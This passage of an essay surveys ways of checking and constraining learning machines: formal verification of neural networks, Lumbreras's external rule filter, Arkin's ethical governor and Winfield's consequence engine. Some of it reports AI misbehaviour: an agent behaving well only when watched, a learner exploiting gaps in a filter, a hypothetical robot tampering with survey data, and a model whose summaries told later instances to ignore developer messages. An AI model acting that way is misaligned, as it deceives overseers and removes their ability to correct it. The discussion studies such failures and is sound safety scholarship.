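| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The drone returns to a steady state after a disturbance |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets safety conditions |
| Classifies small pictures (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | A slight change to the picture does not change the label |
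| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction and stays within an expected range |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Any breach of the grid's physical limits stays within a tolerance |
| Classifies photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | Changing selected pixels does not change the label |

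A verifier that attempts one of these problems may prove the requirement, find a counterexample or run out of time, so a network's presence in the table does not mean that anyone has proved its requirement. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some requirements for VGGNet16 let only one pixel vary, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check than letting every pixel vary a little.

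The benchmark's vision transformers belong to the same broad family of designs as today's language models, but they were limited to two or three layers to make verification practical. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The requirement covers only 100 selected pictures for each network and allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Proving that a label stays the same under such changes gives no evidence about how the network would label a picture that looks quite different from the selected ones.

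Most of these requirements concern a single response, while rules often concern what happens over time. The drone's requirement is an exception, because it covers the outcome of a long series of responses. Proving it requires a description of how the drone moves, for which researchers used another small neural network, trained to imitate the drone's physics. The proof therefore shows that the controller can stabilise this imitation, and whether it can stabilise a real drone depends on how good the imitation is.

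Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, and the rounding can differ between machines and software versions. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on this in 2026, but they concede that an input very close to the boundary of a requirement may count as a violation on one computer and not on another.

A verifier can also contain mistakes. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but they generally don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, they accept the violation only if the second tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if nobody finds an input that refutes it. The AI programming assistant Claude Code, directed by a human team over two months, did most of the work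 on vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026. Vibecheck's high placing is good evidence that it is reliable on these problems, though that evidence comes from testing.

Like a test record, a proof applies to the weights the network had at the time, so further training can invalidate it. One of the competing tools, NNV, can account for small changes to the weights, so a proof might still hold after a little more training. NNV also offers a statistical method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

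The language models behind current AI agents are far outside this range. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input, while large language models have billions of parameters. Faster verifiers would narrow the gap in size, but someone would also have to express what the model must never do as a condition on numbers.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

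People sometimes suggest that verification is hopeless for a deeper reason, a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Let $\varphi_e$ be the function that a program $e$ computes, which is undefined for inputs on which $e$ runs forever. Let $P$ be any property that at least one computable function has and at least one lacks. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time for every program $e$, whether $\varphi_e$ has property $P$.

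The proof shows that such an algorithm could determine whether any program finishes on any input. Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Assume the function that is undefined on every input lacks $P$ (if it has $P$, use the opposite property instead), and pick a program $g$ whose function has $P$. Now take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and build a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and, if that finishes, behaves like $g$. If $M$ finishes on $w$, the new program computes the same function as $g$ and so has $P$. If $M$ runs for ever, so does the new program, whatever its input, and it lacks $P$. The algorithm could therefore determine whether $M$ finishes on $w$ by checking whether the new program has $P$.

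The theorem rules out a checker that takes any possible program and always gives the right answer. It still allows proofs that a particular program keeps to a rule, and it does not apply to checkers that handle only a restricted class of programs, as both methods in this section do. Gordon's plans have finitely many states. A network like those in the competition always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and on a real computer it has finitely many possible inputs. In both cases a complete search would eventually give the answer.

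But there may be far too many possibilities to search in practice, as with the network that reads small black-and-white pictures. For the lifts and neural networks, this limit matters much more than Rice's theorem.

The theorem becomes relevant when a learning system can write any program and run it. No checker can then correctly sort every such program into safe and unsafe. A checker can still avoid approving unsafe programs by rejecting everything it cannot prove safe, as Gordon's quickest method did, but it will also reject some harmless ones.

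### Putting learned content into symbols

Charisi and colleagues observe that if part of a system has learned its behaviour in a non-symbolic form, people need a symbolic representation of what it has learned before they can formally verify it. The proofs about neural networks qualify this claim, because a network's weights and sums are already formulas, and a verifier can reason about them without knowing what they mean.

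Nothing connects those formulas to the words of the rule. A driverless car should not drive at pedestrians, but its network receives a picture as a long list of numbers. The car needs a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which lists represent pictures of them. A stable-label requirement is attractive partly because it can be stated in terms of pixels and labels, without defining a pedestrian.

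One of the 2026 benchmarks gets around the problem with additional networks. A generator network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the chosen distance. This defines "a vehicle at this distance" precisely enough for a proof, but the definition depends on what the generator has learned. If the generator draws vehicles that look nothing like real ones, the proof will cover only the vehicles it draws.

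Aler Tubella and colleagues attach symbols to a system's inputs and outputs, not to its inner workings. In their example, a program recommends films. If the input is an independently produced action film by a female director, the policy requires the recommendations to include at least ten genres, because such films are rare in the data and the recommendations might otherwise be poor. A second program, the "investigator", sends queries to the recommender and describes each output in the policy's terms, such as "high variety". If similar inputs produce conflicting descriptions, this is evidence that the recommender does not follow the policy consistently. The procedure works on a system whose inner workings nobody can interpret, but it gives evidence only about the queries that the investigator tests.

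Charisi and colleagues doubt that anyone will fully verify a complete system, because of its non-symbolic components and its complexity. They think it more realistic to prove properties of the system's core parts and outputs.

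## The proposal of filtered decision-making

Proving things about the core parts of a system is easier if one of those parts is small, never learns and has final control over what the system does. In *The Limits of Machine Ethics*, Lumbreras (2017) proposed putting such a part, a filter, between every learning machine and its actions. Her article was published in a special issue of the journal *Religions* on religion and new technologies, and much of it is about whether machines could ever have values of their own. She thinks current machines cannot, and that they need a filter whatever goals people give them.

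### A classification of approaches

Lumbreras sorts approaches to machine ethics by their aim and by where their norms come from. *Negative* ethics tries to prevent harm, usually through a code that forbids acts such as killing, stealing or lying, while *positive* ethics tries to bring about as much good as possible. For the source of the norms, she uses the familiar terms top-down and bottom-up.

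| | Negative: prevent harm | Positive: do the most good |
|---|---|---|
| **Top-down:** people supply the norm | The machine obeys a code of forbidden actions | The machine maximises something people have chosen, such as trading profit |
| **Bottom-up:** the machine arrives at the norm | The machine works out from experience what is harmful | The machine works out from experience what is good |

The filter is top-down and negative. Her sense of "bottom-up" is stricter than the usual one, which includes any program that learns right and wrong from labelled examples. Suppose a judge rates decisions for fairness and a program learns to reproduce the ratings. On her view, a function that predicts the ratings has emerged in the machine, but the concept of fairness came from the judge. She thinks no existing technology is bottom-up in her sense, so engineers can use only the top row of the table.

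Lumbreras prefers to base the code on laws rather than moral duties. A duty like Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, is hard to turn into a yes or no about a particular action. Laws, regulations and customs are easier to state objectively. She adds that in some fields, such as war, merely obeying the law would be an improvement on how people usually behave. She considers law a necessary first step, to be combined with positive goals, whereas Casey holds that law is all that machine ethics needs.

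### How the filter works

In filtered decision-making, the learning machine can reach a decision but cannot carry it out by itself.

1. The machine takes in information and computes a preliminary decision.
2. It sends this decision over a network to an external module that does not learn.
3. The module checks the decision against the rules for that class of machine.
4. If the decision complies, the module sends it back and the machine acts on it.
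5. If the decision does not comply, the machine takes a default action, which the committee that wrote the rules has chosen as the safest. The programmer also receives a flag and can look into the case.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls this layout a "post-shield" because the check comes after the machine has chosen. In one variation, the machine submits a ranked list of actions and the highest-ranked permitted one is carried out, so the machine falls back on its default less often.

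Lumbreras wants the module online so that people can amend the rules for every trading machine, weapon or care robot of a given class at once. Her example is a robot hotel receptionist designed to improve guests' scores in a satisfaction survey. The robot tries different ways of pleasing guests and keeps those that raise the scores. It could also learn to tamper with the survey data, which probably nobody had thought to forbid. After the first such case, the committee could add a rule that would immediately apply to all robot receptionists. Lumbreras writes that filtering should detect and prevent any unacceptable action before it happens, but it can do this only for actions the rules already cover, so it did not stop the first case in her example.

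The idea comes from the "governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for military robots. Arkin allowed an operator to override the governor, whereas Lumbreras would let an operator override the machine's decision but not the filter, which the operator's command must still pass. The module is separate from the machine so that users and programmers of individual machines cannot affect it. A machine that loses its connection to the module must immediately pause all activity.

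That last requirement needs more thought than she gives it. In the tower, an eleven-minute network failure would stop all sixteen lifts, and everyone who called one at the start would wait longer than the owner's rule allows. Pausing is safe for a robot receptionist but much less safe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Default actions have a similar problem, since some situations have no safe one.

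### Why she also asks for transparency

Lumbreras gives insurance as a case where it is hard to tell whether a machine follows the rules. The law may forbid insurers to treat customers differently because of their race. A learning program that never receives a customer's race can still construct a proxy for it from other information, such as addresses, because this makes its predictions more accurate. A filter that examines one quote at a time would have little evidence of discrimination, because a price of 900 euros for one customer breaks no rule by itself. The discrimination appears only when that price is compared with what other customers pay.

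She proposes restricting which algorithms designers may use, even if the excluded ones perform better. People can read a small decision tree, which reaches its result through a short series of simple questions, but she thinks neural networks need careful examination. "Knowledge extraction" techniques can sometimes clarify what a more complex program has learned. If even that is impractical, the authorities can feed the program invented customer profiles and measure how much the quotes differ between groups. She would avoid this where possible, because the authorities would be looking for violations only after the program has learned to commit them.

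### The argument and its premises

Lumbreras claims that the filter "ensures that the robot will comply with the rules". The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Nobody can check in advance what a learning machine will do.
2. People can check a separate component that does not learn.
3. Every action of the machine has to pass through that component.
4. Therefore people can be sure that the machine will comply, without understanding how it works.

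**Checking the learner.** The first premise is false if taken literally. Gordon rechecked her rovers' plans after every change, and verifiers have proved properties of small neural networks. But the argument requires only that many machines people want to use are too large or too changeable for such proofs, as language-model agents are.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of testing can replace a proof, for a reason beyond unpredictability. An agent that can tell when someone would notice a violation may behave well only in tests, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it, and nobody can check how it behaves when unobserved. A fixed filter gives the same verdict whether or not anyone is watching, so tests of the filter carry over to its use. This seems a better reason for filtering than the one Lumbreras gives,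 because it would still hold if learning machines became quite predictable under test.

A filter has to determine what kind of action a machine is proposing. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) calls this the interface challenge. The same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. Moral rules use descriptions like "murder", while a machine's output is closer to "move finger". Something has to translate between them, and if a neural network does this, the filter contains a part that nobody can verify.

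Lumbreras recognizes much of this difficulty. She says the two main risks in her proposal lie in defining the rules and the possible outcomes of every action objectively, and in establishing the consequences of actions in complex or uncertain settings. She suggests using inference engines, which derive conclusions from stored facts and rules, and fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. These can help only after someone or something has described the situation in the terms the rules use.

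The best reply is to limit which rules the filter has to apply. Baum and colleagues imagine an email agent that negotiates a deal and must not disclose private messages. If disclosing means opening a certain file to outsiders, the surrounding software can withhold access without interpreting the file's contents. A gate can also hold every message to anyone outside an approved list until a person has looked at it. But the agent might paraphrase a secret in an otherwise legitimate message to an approved recipient. Recognising that requires a learned component, and Baum and colleagues concede that the guarantee then becomes an approximation. They propose that the filter refuse doubtful cases and pass them to a human. The second premise is therefore plausible for rules about recipients and permissions, but much less plausible for a general rule against "disclosure".

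A proof that a filter applies its rules correctly does not show that the rules are right. They may be incomplete or conflict with one another. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, shows how much has to be added to a simple traffic rule. Cars must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. A human driver understands how these fit together, but a machine also needs to be told that turning right counts as proceeding and that, say, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Somebody also has to list everything else that counts as unsafe.

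Rules can also conflict. Lumbreras notes that Asimov ranked his laws of robotics to deal with this, but that a ranking will not settle every conflict, so a designer may need further priorities or even a random choice. Jahn and colleagues describe an invented case in which an AI therapist has a rule to protect sensitive data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The rule protects his location, so the system does nothing. A human adviser then adds a rule that foreseeable harm should be reported and ranks it above privacy. In the next version, the patient adds that nobody should intervene. The duty to report now conflicts with a rule to respect patients' wishes, and the two have not been ranked. The architecture leaves this choice to the therapist program, though a guard still checks, for example, that the number it is about to call is an emergency number.

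Other designs choose the least bad violation. The "normative supervisor" that Neufeld describes normally filters out every action that breaks a rule. If no action complies, it scores each action by how much of the rule set that action violates and recommends those with the lowest scores. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) attaches penalties of different sizes to different rules, so that a planner can distinguish a minor offence from harm to a human being.

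All these methods require people to judge beforehand which violations are worse. Supporters of filtering can argue that an incomplete filter still stops whatever its rules cover, and that the committee can add a rule after each new kind of failure. This is a good defence for the hotel surveys, but a poor one where the first failure kills somebody.

**Harm without a checkable action.** Some harm is never proposed as an action that the filter could reject. The caller on floor 80 waits fifteen minutes because no lift sets off, but the wait itself is never a proposed action. The insurance quotes are harmful only as a pattern. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, imagine a killer robot that makes its preparations a week before the victim dies, so a check limited to immediate effects would miss the harm.

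Designers can respond by expanding what the filter checks. It could keep a record of past quotes, or treat leaving a lift idle as an action that needs approval. There are still formal limits on what any filter can enforce. These additions also make the filter larger and more complicated, when its simplicity was the reason people could check it.

**Changing or evading the filter.** A learning machine might find that altering the filter's rules improves its results. Lumbreras's design makes this difficult by keeping the filter outside the machine and preventing the machine from acting without the filter's approval. Baum and colleagues add that the filter must not be stored anywhere the machine can write, including the notes it leaves for later use.

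Even so, a learner can get round a filter without altering it, as some of Ofria's self-copying programs did with his test. Baum and colleagues accept that training with a filter in place will favour behaviour that slips through its gaps. They reply that because the filter is fixed, engineers can search for the same gaps and close them. A filter that cannot learn will give the same verdict on the same action, but the machine may begin to propose actions that nobody had in mind when they wrote the rules. Lumbreras's claim that such a filter is sure to function correctly in the future therefore looks too hopeful.

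With these repairs, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that the machine will not take forbidden actions, as long as the filter can recognise them and the machine can act only through the filter. People can still know this without understanding the learner, which was the attraction of the idea.

### Penalties, trained rules and off switches

A penalty in the learner's objective differs from a filter because it applies only after the learner has acted. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes an agent that learns to play the game Craftax under a rule against killing cows, bats and snails, which are easy food, though the agent can live on plants instead. A detector deducts 10 points whenever the agent kills one of these animals. The game continues after a killing in one version, ends at the fourth killing in another,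 and ends at the first in the strictest. In all three versions, the detector responds only after the animal has been killed.

Baum and colleagues call such a penalty a price. An agent that weighs gains against losses will break the rule whenever doing so earns more than the 10 points it loses, even if it is certain to be caught. Neufeld's results complicate this a little. Neufeld used the normative supervisor, originally a filter, to punish violations while a program learned a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earns points but breaks the rules. The punishments worked whatever their size. However, the program tracked compliance separately from points, and one of the two learning methods ranked the objectives instead of adding them together. Baum and colleagues allow that a strict ranking prevents a large gain from outweighing a rule, but training can still punish only detected violations.

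Some devices have the position of a filter and work like a penalty. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes a "supervisory filter" between a machine's decision $u_0$ and its motors. It replaces the decision with the action $u$ that minimises

$$(u-u_0)^2 + \eta\,\Psi(u),$$

where $\Psi$ measures how unacceptable an action is and $\eta$ sets how much this matters. The first term keeps the correction small. Suppose a car proposes to drive at 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and let $\Psi$ be the square of the excess speed. The chosen speed is then

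$$u = 50 + \frac{10}{1+\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ the car drives at 55, and with $\eta = 9$ it drives at 51. No finite $\eta$ brings it down to 50. A filter in Lumbreras's sense would have blocked every speed above the limit.

A rule that the learner is trained to follow, by contrast, exists only as part of what the learner has learned. Developers now give language models written principles, and Baum and colleagues agree that editing the text changes what an agent does, even without retraining. But the agent learns through training how to get from the text to an action. An agent that always follows the text and one that follows it only when a lapse would be noticed can both avoid all penalties. Agents also write some of the text that guides them. Baum and colleagues report that an unreleased OpenAI model occasionally used its summaries to tell the instance that would continue its task to ignore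 messages from the developer, which OpenAI suspected was due to a bug.

A filter, on the other hand, does not teach the learner to behave. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent that may choose only among permitted actions never learns which violations the forbidden actions would lead to. It may therefore choose badly when rules conflict, and there is no reason to expect it to behave well if someone removes the filter. Engineers can both train a machine to follow a rule and filter its actions.

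A filter can block one decision and allow others without anyone present, whereas an off switch stops the whole machine when a person decides to use it, usually because something has already gone wrong. But an off switch, unlike a filter, needs no rule, so it still works in situations the committee did not foresee.

Lumbreras's filter also doesn't let anyone approve a justified exception on the spot, which people often want from human control. Her committee would have to write the exception into the rules first. Baum and colleagues would let a human decide at the gate, for instance when the email agent is about to forward a private message because it reveals a threat to someone's safety. That seems better for urgent cases, although compliance then depends on that person's judgement.

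### Values and public language

A filter rules out certain actions but gives the machine no goal. For example, a robot receptionist could obey every rule by standing silently behind its desk. Lumbreras therefore thinks that machines also need a positive purpose, and that a programmer has to write it down.

She takes from Javier Leach a distinction between *public* and *personal* languages. All users understand public languages, such as mathematics and programming code, in the same way, and "length" and "wavelength" are public words. Personal languages add subjective information and experience, as in "anger", "beauty" and "justice". Many words fall in between. She thinks "chair" is less exposed to subjectivity than "non-combatant", and "fairness" perhaps the most exposed of all. People can *project* a personal concept into public language, but some of its meaning is lost, though only a little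 when a table of wavelengths replaces colour words. For a self-driving car, "avoid harm" might become "avoid collision with another car or a human being". A robot that serves food could be programmed to weigh the trays and give everyone an equal portion without coming close to understanding justice.

From this she concludes that a learning machine can evolve only values that a programmer expresses in a public language. The machine may discover its own strategy for reaching the goal, but the goal comes from outside. To originate values, a machine would need *subjectivity*, which means having conscious experiences such as feelings, beliefs and desires. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects "spiritual machines" to arise when someone adds a value module to a pattern-recognising brain, but she objects that he never explains how to build the module. She is also unpersuaded by evolutionary models in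 which creatures come to help the weak, because survival guided this behaviour, even though an observer may call it moral.

Her criticism of Kurzweil is fair, though the lack of an explanation means only that nobody has good grounds to expect such machines, not that they are impossible. She mostly limits her conclusion to present technology. She reports the link between values and consciousness as the usual view but gives little argument for it.

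The claim about public language is easier to test, because the Andersons' programs have derived norms that no programmer stated. One program, which Anderson and Anderson (2007) describe in an article also called *Machine Ethics*, used the principle it had found to guide its own behaviour. *GenEth* describes a later one that arrives at principles through a dialogue with ethicists. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons say they modelled the method on John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which one generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the result on further cases, and repeats this until principle and intuition agree. They began with a theory that lists several duties but has no principle for deciding between them when they conflict. The program was supposed to help find that principle, so nobody could have programmed it in at the start.

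If Lumbreras means that a programmer must first state the value in general terms, these programs are counterexamples. She could reasonably reply that people described each case in numbers and said which action was better, so the values still came from people and reached the machine in a public form. Her own example of the fairness judge already allows for this, but it is hard to reconcile with her statement that justice, as a personal concept, cannot define a machine's purpose. An ethicist can say which of two actions is fairer without being able to define fairness, and a machine can learn from a list of such judgments. Her claim therefore holds only in the weaker sense that the values have to come from people.

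A committee that cannot agree on the wording of a filter's rule might still agree on cases. A program could then propose a principle based on those cases, which the committee would read and freeze. *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program, explains that people can trace each clause of a principle back to the cases behind it. One obstacle is that such a principle ranks one action against another, so a filter would have to know the alternatives to the proposed action, and it would still need a cut-off for what to forbid.

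### Whether obeying rules amounts to acting well

Génova and colleagues cite Lumbreras to support the view that a moral code cannot foresee every case, but they don't think learning from examples is the remedy. They argue that the result is mechanical behaviour according to rules, whether people write the code or a machine learns it.

Génova and colleagues mainly criticise the Moral Machine, an MIT project that asked people online whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. It collected 40 million responses from 233 countries. They object that ethics does not consist in imitating the majority. Researchers would want to correct the result if most respondents were biased against women, and they would worry about including sadists in the sample, so they must already have some idea of right and wrong that did not come from the survey. The Andersons consult ethicists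 instead of the public, but somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts.

Génova and colleagues hold that acting well includes good will, critical thinking and recognizing each person as more than an instance of a case. Even if they are right that no program can have these, filtering does not require them. They grant that robots may be able to learn to do the right thing, and that it is important that they do. Fisher and colleagues observe that moral theories can agree on how to act but disagree about why, and they leave open whether a machine needs the reasons. A filter works without them because the people who write its rules can hold the reasons and argue about them. The machine's lack of reasons matters when a case arises that those people did not foresee. Someone who knows why therapists keep secrets also knows when to break one, but the AI therapist stayed idle until a human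 gave it another rule.

Some of the other difficulties that Génova and colleagues raise do affect filters directly. To apply a ban on harming people, a machine must recognise people, foresee the results of its actions, and judge whether those results are good or bad. In war, it might have to tell a child from a humanoid robot built to look like one. A child-care robot would have to weigh the pleasure of a sweet against its effects on health and upbringing, and any weights it used would be rather arbitrary. Narrower rules avoid part of the problem. Under the rule against collisions, a self-driving car does not need a definition of harm, though it must still recognise a human being. However, a car can obey that rule and still cause harm, for example by passing so close to a cyclist that she swerves into a ditch.

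## How a filter judges an action in advance

A filter that keeps a car from forcing the cyclist into the ditch needs either a rule about how much room to leave her or a prediction of how she will react. The best-known filters for robots differ in much the same way. Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor*, designed for armed robots, describes a proposed action in fixed terms and compares the description with a list of rules. The *consequence engine* of Alan Winfield and his colleagues simulates the action and judges the outcome.

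### The ethical governor

Arkin named his governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he described it as a "bolt on" component at the end of an existing control system, where it grants or denies permission to fire. His team tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the governor is generally considered the first program to reason explicitly about ethics.

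The governor stores each rule as a short record with a plain-language description, the rule's origin and a logical condition. A *prohibition* states when the robot must not attack, and an *obligation* states when it must. The laws of war stay in the governor from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement change with the mission, because the armed forces draw them up for a particular operation.

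When the robot's control program proposes an attack, the governor turns the sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The attack must then pass four tests.

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation applies, for example an order to attack enemy convoys.
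4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit.

If the attack fails any of these tests, the governor blocks it, and the simulated aircraft continues its mission. The governor also reports which rule prevented the attack, so the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative. The third test makes the governor stricter than Lumbreras's filter, because the robot also needs a positive reason to fire.

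In one trial, the aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside the permitted zone. Its control program proposed to attack, as it did for every enemy target it identified. One prohibition protects cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, and it applied if the target was near a cultural landmark. The team had entered the cemetery as a landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

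In another trial, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. An obligation required an attack and no prohibition ruled it out, so the decision depended on the fourth test. A person rates each target's military necessity from 1 to 5, which sets the acceptable harm, from none at level 1 to high damage at level 5. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, discards release points that would break a prohibition, and chooses the remaining point with the least expected harm. In this trial, it chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

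The governor stops searching as soon as it finds an acceptable release point for a weapon. It therefore never checked whether a missile, which is less effective but has a far smaller blast, would have spared the taxi too. A commander may want this, but the governor "minimises" harm only for the most effective weapon that stays within the limit.

Arkin's team assumed that robots will eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately in the confusion of battle. As Dennis and Fisher point out, the scenarios used in the trials already included this information. The trials therefore show that the rules lead to the intended verdict when the situation is described correctly, but not that a robot could produce such a description. Arkin told Weng that he never intended the system for use in the field.

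Arkin also kept machine learning out of the military version because he feared that a robot would begin to generalise about whom it may attack. One part of the wider design, an "ethical adaptor", does adjust itself. If a strike causes more damage than the robot had estimated, the adaptor makes the robot less likely to release the weapon in similar circumstances, and after enough bad results the robot stops attacking altogether. Arkin compares this to guilt. The adjustment carries little of the risk he feared because it only makes the robot more cautious, but it happens only after a strike has caused excess damage.

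### What a rule loses when it becomes code

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), Matthias, the philosopher who described the responsibility gap, called existing attempts to handle robot morality by algorithm misleading and dangerous. Charisi and colleagues drew on him to argue that code can hold only one reading of an abstract term, because programmers cannot provide for every context.

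People who think it wrong to attack a funeral are usually thinking of the mourners, but the coded condition measures only the distance to a landmark. If the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, the governor would have found no landmark nearby, and that prohibition would not have protected them. The same prohibition would have protected a tank crew that parked beside the cemetery for lunch.

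Arkin's answer is to use the filter only in narrow settings. He told Weng that nobody can capture all of human morality or all the laws of war, and that his team never tried. They write only the rules that matter in one limited situation, such as clearing a building or dealing with a sniper. He would also restrict robots with this filter to high-intensity war between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency. Charisi and colleagues agree that symbolic rules work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context.

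This reply is partly reasonable, since someone clearing a building needs no general theory of cultural property. But the few remaining rules still contain words like "civilian" and "surrendered", and in a dark room it may be very unclear whether a man with raised hands has surrendered. The situation can also move outside the narrow domain. If a family turns out to be living in the building, the situation is no longer the one the rules were written for, and none of the four tests checks for that.

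Matthias also thought that the governor fails to distinguish between laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, a German interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), he used the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, taken from Arkin's own book, as an example. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory, and Matthias read this as covering airliners. He concluded that the rules contradict each other and so cannot bind a machine.

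The governor would have resolved this conflict, because a single prohibition stops an attack, whatever the obligations require. An airliner would be safe as long as the robot recognised it as civilian. But Arkin's team chose the order of the tests, which is not in the Kosovo rules as Matthias quotes them.

His objection to the name seems to me stronger than his objection to the rules, and it has nothing to do with programming.

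A steam engine's governor keeps its speed steady, which is what the owner wants. But an army that installs an ethical governor wants to win, and impartial rules will sometimes favour the enemy. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that the program is secret and that nobody outside a small group of developers has checked it. He would have independent people design such modules, and he would make the code public.

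### The consequence engine

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole while a robot a few steps away heads for its own destination. Driving on violates no prohibition, so a filter that only vetoes actions won't stop the robot. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that sometimes puts itself at risk to keep another robot from harm.

It works in a loop.

1. The robot lists the moves open to it.
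2. For each move, an internal simulation predicts what will happen to the robot and to everyone nearby, using simple assumptions about how the others move and where they are heading.
3. The engine scores the predicted outcome for each of them: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the moves that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes on the moves with the lowest score for the person.
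5. The robot's ordinary controller chooses among the moves that remain, as Winfield explains in Robohub's *Ethical robots*.

For the person walking towards the hole, the scores might look like this.

| Robot's move | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to its destination | 0 | 10 |
| Stay where it is | 0 | 10 |
| Cross the person's path | 4 | 4 |

The engine lets through only the last move, so the robot goes ahead with a collision it would normally avoid. If the person were walking away from the hole, the first two moves would both score 0 for the person, and the robot would drive on.

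The physical robots used a slightly different method. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the program scored each move with a weighted sum of how close it brought the robot to its goal and to the people, and whether it endangered the robot or anyone else. The program then chose the move with the highest score. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one respect can outweigh a danger in another, but Winfield's group chose weights that gave the same priorities as the simple rule.

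### Trials with a hole

Winfield's group tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck carried the engine and had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks, without the engine, stood in for people and drove towards the hole. They turned aside when something got in their way, so the first robot could rescue them by moving into their path. An external tracking system followed the robot's movements.

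The robot never fell into the hole itself. With one "person" in danger, it saved it every time. With two in danger, it saved both in 9% of runs, exactly one in about 49%, and neither in about 42%.

Dennis and colleagues attribute these results to noise and to small differences at the start, which affected who moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both people. A lack of time explains why the robot rarely saved both, but it explains less well why the robot so often saved neither, since it had always succeeded when there was only one person to save. The scoring may have contributed, because it gives the robot no reason to prefer one person to the other, so a slight change in their positions could redirect it halfway through a rescue.

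Most earlier work on robot ethics had been theoretical or had used only simulations (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), so a trial with physical machines was an advance. But the stand-ins for people moved predictably and always gave way, which made them much easier to rescue than people would be. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) calls the robot "minimally ethical". It appears to follow Asimov's first and third laws, which tell a robot to protect people and then itself, but Winfield doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

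Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that it is much easier to build a robot that considers consequences than one that follows duties, because a simulation can estimate consequences. The comparison with Arkin's governor suggests, however, that programming a duty is not especially hard once someone has described the situation in the terms the duty uses. The hole experiment avoided the difficulty of producing such a description because falling into a hole depends on position, which a computer can work with directly.

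### What the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues wanted a guarantee as well as test results. They wrote a new version of the engine suited to model checking (the exhaustive search that Gordon used on her rovers) and placed it in a much simpler world, a five-by-five grid with a robot, two people and a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

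The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. It could not confirm that people never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved the weaker claim that a person never falls in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

A further calculation showed that the first person never fell, while the second fell with a probability of about 72% because of the robot's opening move. Before either person had moved, nobody appeared to be in danger, so the robot went to the far corner, the nearest safe point to its destination. From there, the hole was in the way whenever the second person needed help. The engine had judged the opening move harmless because it looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless move will leave the robot with only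 bad ones. Dennis and colleagues list this among its limits.

They also checked the engine on its own, without a world to act in. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each one have any combination of four bad outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four together. Across all of these cases, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole only when it had predicted the same for the other three.

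This proof concerns priorities and holds for any predictions the engine receives. It does not show that the predictions are true, and it applies to the new program, not the one that drove the e-pucks.

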